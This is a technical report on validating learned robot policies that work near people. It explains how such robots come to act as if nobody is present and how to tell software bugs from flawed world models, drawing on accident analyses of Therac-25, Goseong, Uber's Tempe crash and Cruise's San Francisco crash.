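# Validating learned robots around people: finding false assumptions before deployment

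## What a learned robot takes for granted about people

Industrial robot arms have traditionally repeated motions that a programmer wrote in advance, mostly behind a fence. A newer kind of arm runs on a learned policy, a control program that maps sensor readings to motion and is fitted to recorded data. Such an arm can pack mixed goods or sort waste, where the positions of objects keep changing, and much of that work happens next to people. Validating it means finding out, before it shares a workspace with anyone, whether it moves acceptably when a person is there. This is hard because a learned robot can do its task well and run software that works exactly as written, yet still move as if the space around it were empty.

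In an invented example, a two-armed packing robot stands at a table facing one worker, who fills her own boxes from the same goods. About 40 times an hour, her arm enters the space the robot is using, and each time counts as one entry. What the robot does at an entry depends on how it acquired its motions.

### Learning from demonstrations

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot close to this one. Its two arms, mounted 0.82 metres apart at a table with a person on the far side, packed pencil cases and staplers into mailer boxes. An operator first teleoperated both arms with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. Three cameras on the robot's side, one at each wrist and one on a pole between the arms, took ten images a second, which the team stored with the pose of the arms and the operator's commands. The team collected 203 such demonstrations of box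 packing with a person present, totalling 2.73 hours.

They then fine-tuned π0.5, an openly available pretrained network, by continuing its training on the new recordings. At each of 5,000 steps, the training procedure compared the motions the network produced with what the operators did at the same moments, and adjusted the network's internal numbers to narrow the difference. The finished policy receives three images, a written instruction and 14 numbers for the pose of the two arms (position, orientation and gripper). It outputs the next ten small movements, each as 14 numbers. The robot carries out the first four, and the cycle repeats. No input or output stands for a person, so a hand over the table reaches the network only as pixels. Those pixels change the motion usefully only to the extent that the demonstrations contained a reason for them to.

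Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes any policy in the general form a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g). The action a_t at time t is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the history h_t of observations and earlier actions, and on the task g. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy in which a large network turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Examples include π0.5 and OpenVLA. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and, according to *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), learned from nearly one million demonstrations on real robots.

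The older design, still common, is a pipeline of separate modules. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a recent one for robot arms. Its perception module builds a three-dimensional scene from the first camera image, with a shape for every object. The planning module searches for a collision-free path through that scene, and the execution module follows the path without using the camera again. Anyone who reaches in after the first image is missing from the scene, so the arm will not go around them.

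Pipelines meant for use around people add a person detector and keep its results up to date. *Follow-Bench 2.0* (2026) studies wheeled robots that follow a walking person. The software keeps a track of each pedestrian's position and velocity. Whenever the detector finds the pedestrian, a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with a noisy measurement, updates the track. If the detector misses a few frames, the filter predicts the pedestrian's position from the earlier estimate. The planner uses only these estimates, never the images. This works well for short gaps, but if the pedestrian stops during one, the planner steers around a place where nobody is standing. The planner also can't account for a pedestrian the detector has never found, because that person has no track.

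### Stored beliefs and implied ones

If the packing robot were a pipeline of this sort, its memory would contain an entry such as "no person in zone 2". An engineer could log that entry, compare it with video of the table, and count how often it was false. Now suppose the same robot runs on a VLA, and its arms sweep through zone 2 at full speed while the worker's hand is there. The robot is moving as it would if it relied on that entry, but there may be no such entry to log.

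A robot's world model here means the picture of its surroundings that it acts on, whether the robot stores that picture explicitly or its behaviour merely implies it. A person-absent assumption is any part of a world model that makes the robot act as if no person were in reach. The phrase "a VLA's assumptions" is shorthand for what the VLA does under given conditions and does not imply that the network reasons about people.

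The literature uses the term less consistently. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators among its uses. Zhu adds that even an action policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world. One of these, which this report calls a video simulator, is a learned network that generates the camera images a robot would see after its actions. It needs a separate name because testers use it as a tool. A video simulator can show a hand on the table in detail while the policy under test moves as if the hand were not there.

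Is it legitimate to ascribe a world model to a network that nobody built one into? The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, since the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that points the other way. They consider an agent that can reach many different goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. From such an agent's choices alone, an algorithm can recover the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another. It does this by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which one the agent goes for, as this reveals which of the two the agent's policy treats as more likely to succeed. For a transition whose true probability is P, the error of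 the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events than for common ones. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that there can be low-probability transitions that the agent is not required to learn. An hour contains 36,000 steps of a tenth of a second, so the worker's 40 entries an hour have a probability of roughly 0.001 per step. So a robot could be very good at packing with a world model that does not include her arm.

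It is uncertain how far this applies to a real VLA. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whereas a wrist camera shows only part of the scene. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomised agent is worse. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action, and it is unclear whether this applies to a network trained to imitate the next ten movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained small auxiliary models, or probes, to predict from OpenVLA's internal activations how the scene would change from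 one state to the next. The probes did significantly better than the baseline, which is some direct evidence of a world model inside a VLA. They were tested on changes of state in general, so the results do not show whether anything in the network corresponds to a person. A tester can leave that question open, because the worker is affected only by how the robot acts. If its arms move through an occupied zone as they would through an empty one, the robot is in practice assuming that the zone is empty.

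### Fences, distance and force

Most of the ways workplaces protect people from robots predate learned policies. The simplest is a fence with a gate, and opening the gate stops the robot. Behind the fence, the assumption that no person is present is true, so the robot can safely operate on it. Some of the newest robots still work this way. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in 2026 describes Agility's humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory.

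Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot work near people without a fence. Sensors measure the distance between robot and person, and the controller slows the robot as the distance shrinks and stops it below a minimum. That minimum must be at least the combined distance the robot and person can travel while the system reacts and brakes. For example, if a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the robot needs 0.4 seconds from detection to standstill, the hand alone travels 0.8 metres before the robot stops.

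Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact from injuring them. The arm moves with so little force, or gives way so readily, that pressure on the body stays below set limits. These limits are different for a brief blow, from which the body part can recoil, and for contact that traps it against something.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in workplaces that admit working adults but not the public. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot as a partly completed machine, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) sets them for the finished application built around the robot, including all the methods just described. The standard does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can reach.

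A robot's safety layer consists of the sensors and controls that can slow or stop it independently of the learned policy. Examples include an interlocked gate and a laser scanner wired to the brakes. If the packing policy tends to retreat from a hand, that behavior is not part of the safety layer.

### What the learned policy changes

These methods leave a gap when the robot is learned. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that one can validate only an application as collaborative, and it counts the workpieces and the task program as parts of the application. To use ISO's own examples, an arm that is harmless with a box of paper tissues in its gripper is dangerous with a hot metal bolt. When a person wrote the program, an integrator can go through it path by path, find the places where the arm could trap a hand against the edge of a box, and measure the force there.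 In a learned robot, a network replaces the task program and the arm's next motion depends on the next set of images, so the integrator has no list of paths to go through.

The main problem with a learned policy is that nobody can predict what it will do with new images. The Wall Street Journal report's distinction between "deterministic" and "probabilistic" machines is only roughly right, because engineers can make a learned policy deterministic, so that the same images always produce the same motion. Doing so would help little, since the same images never recur on a working packing table.

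Each of the conventional methods runs into this problem at the packing table. A fence would stop the worker and the robot from sharing the table. Speed and separation monitoring, with a minimum distance of 0.8 metres or more, would halt the arms at nearly every entry, 40 times an hour. The owner would be under pressure to shrink the zone until the robot could get its work done, and the safety of a reaching hand would then again depend partly on what the policy does near it. Power and force limiting covers the tools, objects and postures that somebody analysed, but it offers little assurance when the policy picks up a box cutter that the worker was supposed to pack. Even a stop that works perfectly doesn't change the policy, so after the restart the robot will make the same motion at the next entry.

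Experiments with objects suggest that a capable policy will not necessarily avoid an obstruction just because it can see it. In *VLPSA* (2026), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl, all with a clear path, and the arm then ran into several of the obstacles they placed in the scene. In *VLA-Stem* (2026), a VLA fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task collided in 73 to 100 per cent of trials with static or moving obstacles, before the team added a safety mechanism. The samples were small (15 trials for each task and scenario), both teams offered a remedy, and the obstacles were not people. But the explanation applies to people too. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) observes that training can teach a policy to avoid a hazard, provided that the demonstrations represent it. The usual performance measures would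 not have revealed the problem, because most benchmarks for robot arms treat the robot as the only thing in the workspace that acts, according to *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026).

The more often the worker reaches in, the more reliable the policy has to be. Forty entries an hour make 320 in an eight-hour shift and 80,000 in a year of 250 shifts. That rate is modest compared with the box-packing task Song and colleagues designed, in which the robot has to give way about three times per trial. At the pace of their recordings (203 in 2.73 hours), that would be about 220 times an hour. At the invented table, a policy that mishandles one entry in 10,000 would do so about eight times a year, but most likely not at all in the 1,600 entries of its first week.

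## Telling a software bug from a mistaken world model

Suppose one of those eight mishandled entries a year has just happened. The packing robot's left arm swept through zone 2 and pushed the worker's hand against the edge of a box. The manufacturer has the log of the run and must decide what to repair. Correcting a line of code would solve the problem if a programmer had swapped two camera feeds, but there is no faulty line to correct if all the code ran as written and the robot moved as though zone 2 were empty.

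### Faults, insufficiencies and process models

The car industry has a separate standard for each of these situations. ISO 26262 covers faults, which are abnormal conditions that can make part of a vehicle fail, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has failed. It calls the cause a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do, such as a missing rule for how a robot arm should respond to a hand. In a performance insufficiency, the description is adequate but the technology falls short of it, as when a hand detector misses a hand in a dark glove.

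A functional insufficiency can remain in a machine for years without hurting anyone. It leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition, a situation in the world such as the dark glove, occurs. Robot engineers who use these terms are borrowing them from ISO 21448, which applies only to road vehicles.

A software bug, in the narrow sense, is code that departs from its specification. In a robot with a learned policy, engineers specify the program that feeds images to the network and carries out its commands, so that program can contain bugs. But no document specifies which motion the network should produce from which images. If the surrounding code is correct and the arm still drives through an occupied zone, the failure is a functional insufficiency.

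Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, analyzes such accidents by examining the controller. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats any person or program that steers a process as a controller. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls, which is updated by feedback. In many accidents the process model does not match reality, and the controller does something that would have been safe if the model had been correct. The model may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong later because feedback is missing or late, or because the controller handles good feedback badly. In the terms used so far, a process model is a world model that an STPA analyst writes down as part of the design.

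A software bug can also put a false entry in the world model, so engineers who find one still have to work out how it arose. For example, a program that misreads a timestamp may place the worker's hand where it was a second ago.

### A procedure for a failure log

The engineers first look for the person in the raw sensor data. If a camera delivered no images, the hardware failed. If the camera worked but a box blocked its view of the person's hand, the designers placed the sensors where they could not detect the hand, which is a functional insufficiency. If the hand is clearly visible, the fault occurred after the data reached the robot.

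They then replay the run with the person's true position and class in place of the robot's own estimates. If the arm now slows down, the planner could handle the situation and the false belief came from detection or tracking. If the arm still sweeps through the zone, the fault is in the rules the robot uses to choose its motion. Substituting position and class separately is useful because the robot may have only one of them wrong. HARP-Bench, the benchmark mentioned above, includes a similar comparison of one planner with and without information about the person.

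A replay is trustworthy only through the robot's first changed decision. Once the robot moves differently from the recorded one, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen. The rest of the run needs a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions change what it sees next. A VLA may also have no place where an engineer could insert a person's true position. Engineers can instead alter the images or restage the scene and see whether the motion changes, but an altered image may also affect the network for reasons unrelated to the person.

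In the third step, the engineers compare the code with its specification, beginning with the part to which the replay has led them. They may find a bug that had nothing to do with the accident, as most large programs contain some. So they finish by asking whether a flawless implementation of the same specification would have done the same thing. The last two steps can turn out in four ways:

| Does the code depart from its specification? | Would a flawless implementation have done the same? | Diagnosis |
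|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A software bug caused the failure |
| No | Yes | A functional insufficiency caused it |
| Yes | Yes | Both exist, but repairing the bug would not have prevented the failure |
| No | No | Look again: failed hardware, a different software version on the robot, or an ambiguous specification |

An accident can involve several false beliefs with different origins, in which case the engineers need to go through the steps for each belief.

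### An ordinary bug, for comparison

The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, moved heavy equipment around a patient, though the machine was not a robot in the usual sense. A turntable placed different devices in the path of the beam. In a 1993 investigation of the machine's accidents, Leveson and Turner traced an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 to a single variable. The program was supposed to check the equipment's position whenever this variable was not zero. A set-up routine, which ran hundreds of times before each treatment, was meant to keep the variable above zero by adding one to it on every pass. But the variable occupied one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at such a moment, and the beam came on with the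 turntable in the wrong position.

By this procedure, the fault was clearly a software bug, because the program was meant to make the check every time and a flawless implementation would have done so. The manufacturer corrected it by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding one. Leveson and Turner still warned against treating a single bug as the whole explanation, because the machine relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware.

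### Goseong: a robot with no category for a person

On 7 November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers onto pallets in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of his injuries. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Press reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box, as in The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* and The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023).

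The police at first believed that the sensor had recognised the man as a box, according to The Asia Business Daily. By 9 November they had changed their account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station says the robot simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, and has no advanced artificial intelligence. A second, unnamed official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". He said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot.

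The two accounts call for different remedies. If the sensor mistook the man's body for a box, a better sensor might have saved him. If it detected the box he was carrying, its reading was correct, and a perfect box detector would have triggered the same grip. The false assumption was that a box within reach never has a person holding it. A machine that distinguishes only between "box" and "no box" cannot represent a person, so an engineer replaying the accident could not enter the man's true position. A rule that keeps the arms unpowered while anyone is within their reach would have protected him.

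The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reports that the police also said early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine. Even if that is right, a robot's designers can foresee that somebody will come close to inspect it. The Telegraph cites a study of 41 deaths caused by industrial robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, which found that nearly four out of five accidents happened during routine maintenance.

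The diagnosis is provisional. The police made these statements within two days of the accident, while still investigating whether the machine had a technical defect. The man had reportedly come because of a problem with the sensor, so faulty hardware is a real possibility. The second official's account makes a functional insufficiency the most likely explanation, but it is based on one anonymous official's interpretation of a video.

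### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

The evidence is much better for the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck her at 39 mph. The main source is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. It includes a record of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

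| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
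| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road all this time, but the software never predicted that she would cross, and until the last moments it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and on a goal typical of the object's class. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it stopped using her past positions, treated her as a new object with no known movement, and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software gave her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to travel along the lane.

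The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

We can also make a good estimate from the report of what a replay with the truth would show. Uber's software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no preset goal, but it could use their observed speed to predict a crossing if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Had it done so here, it would have had ample time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Braking at roughly 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) would have stopped it within that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², so the error that mattered was in classification and tracking.

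The NTSB describes the loss of tracking history as part of the design, which "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so a flawless implementation would have lost the history too. The system's changing classifications of the pedestrian were a performance insufficiency, and the rule that discarded her tracking history was an insufficiency of specification. A person pushing a bicycle across the road between crosswalks was the triggering condition for both.

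By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly recognized that an object was fully in the car's path, but the car still did not brake hard. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the full 7 m/s² would take 1.4 seconds. After the one-second delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within these limits. In that case, the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, with no hard braking to reduce the impact.

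Correcting the woman's classification at this late stage would have changed little. These braking rules depended on the assumption that the operator was watching the road, but she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the software's design to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

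### San Francisco: a false belief and a wrong map

The accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is harder to classify. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted technical analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

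After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car on the spot or pulled over, depending partly on which side of the car was hit. It determined the side from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors used for this purpose. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

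Another sensor, a camera on the car's left side, captured her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

In the replay step, substituting her true class would have changed nothing, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. With her true position, however, the software would have classified the impact as frontal rather than side and made an emergency stop. An engineer who had learned from Tempe to look for unstable classes would have repaired the wrong component.

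Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. It did find that the car's map mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car had already stopped in that lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the mislabelling led the software to search for a better place. The error resembles a software bug in that the map didn't match the road it was meant to record, just as buggy code doesn't match its specification.

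With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, but only because of the lane in which it hit the pedestrian. In an inner lane, a car with a perfect map and the same false belief about a side impact would have pulled over with her underneath. Exponent accordingly names the misread impact as the root cause of the car's movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting the map would have removed one way for the false belief to cause harm, but the car would still have held that belief.

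*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) finds further false assumptions in the seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian. The software had tracked her and the other car, and 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. About two seconds before impact, it lost continuous track of her, and from then on the taxi moved as if she were no longer nearby. It braked only a quarter of a second before impact, in response to an unidentified occupied space. Braking half a second earlier, when she landed in the lane, would have avoided the contact.

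Exponent and Koopman draw different conclusions from that half-second. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. Koopman replies that some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit her, and that a pedestrian who has just been struck a few feet away cannot have gone far. Koopman's argument is stronger for validation. A human driver's limits may matter for deciding who is to blame, but the taxi's world model lost track of a person its sensors could still partly detect, and that is worth fixing regardless of what a human would have done.

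Exponent may have missed a bug when it found no software faults. It worked for Cruise, relied on Cruise's data and acknowledged that it did not have time to evaluate all aspects of the software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the firm is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the published material shows Cruise in the most favourable light possible. The finding that the software misread the impact is more credible, because Cruise had little to gain from blaming its own software for the dragging.

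### Why reviews and regression tests miss it

A code review compares the code with its specification, so if both contain the same false assumption, the reviewer approves the code. Suppose the packing robot is a pipeline whose specification says, "If the detector reports no person in zone 2, the arms may cross it at full speed." The reviewer confirms that the code does this, but doesn't check whether the detector's report is true when a gloved hand lies on the table.

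Regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken, have the same weakness. Their expected results come from the specification or from earlier runs that somebody considered correct. A test for the packing robot would feed the planner a report of "no person", expect full speed, and pass. Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help, because if the designers never thought of a case, there is no code for it, and the tests can run every existing line without exposing the problem.

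A test suite can even keep a mistaken assumption in place. If Uber's engineers had written a test requiring the software to discard an object's history whenever its class changed, the old software would have passed and the version Uber introduced after the crash would have failed. A programmer who trusted the suite might then have undone the improvement.

Long experience on the road can leave a false assumption undetected. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, according to the NTSB, but a drive cannot expose the assumption that nobody will cross away from a crosswalk unless somebody does. The Cruise problem was rarer still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would encounter such an event by chance, but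 the recall covered 950 units of the driving software, and 950 cars each driving an assumed 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in 105 days.

People who share the assumption are also likely to reject the scenario that would disprove it. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who said after the accident that requiring their software to track a pedestrian through such an impact was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

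For a learned policy, the counterpart of a regression test is often a set of demonstrations that the developers held out of the training data. If they recorded every demonstration with no person present, the policy can score perfectly on the held-out set even if it relies on the assumption that no one is there.

A test may expose the mistake if its expected result comes from a source other than the specification, such as a measured distance between the arm and a real hand. A second system with different assumptions can also help. The Tempe car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own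 product and assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have performed, but they suggest that the scene itself did not make the collision inevitable.

### Is an omission in the specification a bug?

Engineers disagree about whether a mistaken world model is a software bug, and the Cruise documents contain both answers. Exponent identified no software faults. Some weeks earlier, Cruise had told NHTSA that the same post-collision behaviour was a defect in its collision detection subsystem, present in all 950 units, and that a software update would remedy it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, also treated the recall as a response to safety defects.

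The case for calling an omission a bug is that people outside the development team have no reason to care about its internal documents. A robot that crushes a hand is defective, and its maker can't reasonably defend it by saying that it met the maker's own specification. Calling the omission a bug also makes someone responsible for fixing it by a set date. The drawback is that the label encourages narrow repairs, because engineers usually close a bug report by making the reported failure go away. Cruise assured the regulator that with the update its car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It had also searched its driving data and run extensive simulations for comparable circumstances, so it looked beyond the single event. But responding correctly to a person lying low in front of the car would not have enabled the software to foresee a collision between two other road users. Cruise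 has since ceased operations, so its robotaxis will not provide more evidence of how far the repair went.

If "bug" is defined narrowly, following ISO 21448, an omission from the specification is a functional insufficiency, and changing the code is only part of the remedy. The engineers also have to correct the specification, look for other situations it leaves out, and retest the system with those included. Until then, they may need to restrict where the robot works or add protection that does not depend on the missing rule. Leveson has long argued that serious accidents involving software mostly stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. If she is right, a company that investigates only bugs in the narrow sense will miss most of what can hurt people. The narrow definition can also mislead the public, who may take a finding of "no software faults" to mean that the company is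 not to blame.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the parties say which specification they mean. A company might have a general requirement that the robot must not injure anyone and a detailed design that never mentions hands. Code that ignores a hand conforms to the design but violates the general requirement, so it is a bug only when judged against the general requirement.

A learned policy may have only the general requirement to meet, because nobody wrote a detailed design for the network's motions. Under the broad definition, every dangerous motion would then count as a bug, even though a programmer would have no faulty line of code to correct. The available remedies are different training data, limits on the robot's use and a safety layer, which are all remedies for a functional insufficiency. The narrow definition is therefore more useful to a tester. A manufacturer that prefers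 the broad definition can still choose the right repair if its bug reports record whether the code, the specification or the training was at fault.

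## How a robot comes to act as if nobody is there

Most failures of the packing robot would look alike on video, with the arms crossing zone 2 at full speed while the worker's hand is there. These failures have at least eight possible causes, which can arise anywhere from the recording of the training data to the last calculation before the arm moves. Each cause leaves a different trace for a tester to look for. Training data without people in it and faulty camera images can mislead any learned policy. Class lists, thresholds and tracks matter mostly in pipelines, where a detector and a tracker process the camera images before the planner uses the results.

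### Training data without people

Imitation training narrows the gap between the network's motions and the operators'. In simplified form, the average gap is

L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²,

where oᵢ is what the robot's sensors delivered at recorded moment i, aᵢ is the motion the operator commanded, π(oᵢ) is the motion the network would produce, and N is the number of moments. In human-absent data, meaning demonstrations recorded with nobody sharing the workspace, no oᵢ contains a person. A network that stops for a hand and a network that drives through it can then have exactly the same L, and only chance or earlier training decides which of them comes out.

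Filming an ordinary shift would be of limited help. At the invented table, 40 entries of about a second each take up roughly 1 per cent of an hour, so a network could ignore them all and still match the operator for the other 99 per cent.

Song and colleagues measured the effect of recording demonstrations with a person in the workspace, which they call human-present data. Their dataset contains 10,563 demonstrations of 60 tasks, totaling 164 hours. They tested six tasks, including four that a robot can also do alone. In two of these four, box packing and waste sorting, the robot and the person work side by side and take different items from the same table. In the other two, the person points to the donut the robot should serve or the container it should put a bread roll in. The team recorded a second, human-absent set for all four tasks with the same robot operator in the same room. The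 sets were close in size, with 212 demonstrations of box packing without a person and 203 with one, and 202 demonstrations of waste sorting without a person and 189 with one.

The team fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on each set separately for the same number of steps, then ran each resulting policy 20 times with a person at the table. A trial succeeded only if the robot handled its objects correctly, followed the order or cue the task required, and never touched the person or anything the person was holding.

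Both VLAs did better after training on demonstrations with a person present, especially in side-by-side work. Collisions were the most common failure there, and training with people present sharply reduced them in both VLAs. The policies trained without people had slightly more demonstrations, so their collisions can't be explained by too few demonstrations. There was no such gap in donut serving, where the written instruction already gave the donut's position in the row, so a policy could ignore the person and still succeed. Testing only that task would have made the two kinds of training look equally good.

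For the policies trained with people, the team also counted entries in the videos and noted whether the robot visibly retreated or collided. They stopped counting in each trial at the first failure of any kind.

| Policy | Task | Entries | Robot retreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Waste sorting | 43 | 43 (100 per cent) |
| π0.5 | Box packing | 49 | 49 (100 per cent) |
| GR00T N1.6 | Waste sorting | 47 | 89 per cent |
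| GR00T N1.6 | Box packing | 63 | 95 per cent |

GR00T N1.6 failed to retreat about eight times in 110 entries. At that rate, it would fail roughly three times an hour at the invented table. π0.5 had no collisions in 92 entries, which is encouraging, but the record is short. A policy that hit the hand in one entry out of 50 would still have about a 16 per cent chance of getting through 92 entries without a collision, and it would hit the worker about six times in a shift of 320 entries.

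In an early version of waste sorting, the operators paused the robot's arms in place when a person approached. The demonstrations therefore included people and the operators' responses to them, yet the trained policy frequently hit people. Once the operators moved the arms back instead, the policy learned to move away from an approaching person. Song and colleagues give no counts for this, and it was not a controlled comparison. A pause may give the network very little to copy, because the operator's commands are near zero, as they are in many harmless moments. An arm that stops in the middle of the table is also still in the way of the person's hand. Song and colleagues credit their results to the whole recording procedure, not to human presence alone.

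That procedure also controlled what the operators reacted to. An operator who knows the sequence of steps in advance, or hears the worker say she is about to reach in, may pull the arms back before the worker's hand appears in any image. The recording then shows a retreat with no visible reason, and the network cannot learn from it when to retreat. Song and colleagues therefore prohibited any signal between the robot's operator and the other person that the recordings did not capture.

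The learned behaviour carried over fairly well to people who looked different. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 75.8 per cent to 65.0 per cent when the person wore colours absent from the training data, and to 64.2 per cent with people of other body shapes. Each average covers 120 trials, so the drops amount to 13 and 14 more failures respectively. Song and colleagues attribute them mainly to mishandled objects, while retreating from people remained largely stable. The policies did misread pointing gestures more often when body shapes were new.

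When two people sorted waste next to each other, π0.5 avoided a collision at 44 of 46 entries. Both collisions happened while the two people were moving at once, which could not occur in demonstrations with one person. The training had removed the assumption that nobody is there, but not the assumption that there is at most one person.

A robot can also learn to act as if someone is there when nobody is. When every demonstration of storing bread included a person pointing, the trained π0.5 policy waited for a gesture even with nobody there. On the two tasks where the team tried it, training on demonstrations with and without a person gave the highest success rate in both situations.

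A buyer may well start from a general policy trained around people and fine-tune it on demonstrations with nobody present. Song and colleagues leave for future work whether the policy stays cautious after such fine-tuning. Until that is known, the buyer should examine the fine-tuning data as closely as the original training data. A tester can do this before the robot moves, by counting how often a person enters the scene in the data and noting what the operator did each time. In tests on the robot itself, if the caution has been lost, the arm will follow nearly the same path whether or not a hand is in the way.

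### Closed lists of object classes

A pipeline's detector usually chooses from a fixed list of classes. In a common design, the network computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The probabilities always add up to one, so some class on the list always comes out as the most likely. Suppose the packing robot's list is "box", "pencil case" and "stapler", and a hand in a brown glove gets scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula gives "box" a probability of 73 per cent. Only the differences between the scores matter, so scores of 12.0, 10.5 and 10.1 would give the same result. A hand that hardly resembles anything on the list can therefore be logged with the same confidence as a slightly ambiguous box.

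Some detectors have an extra class, "background", for everything not on their list of objects. This can be worse than mislabeling a person as a box, because a planner treats "background" as free space but might steer around a box. The robot in Goseong had no correct label for a man, with or without a background class.

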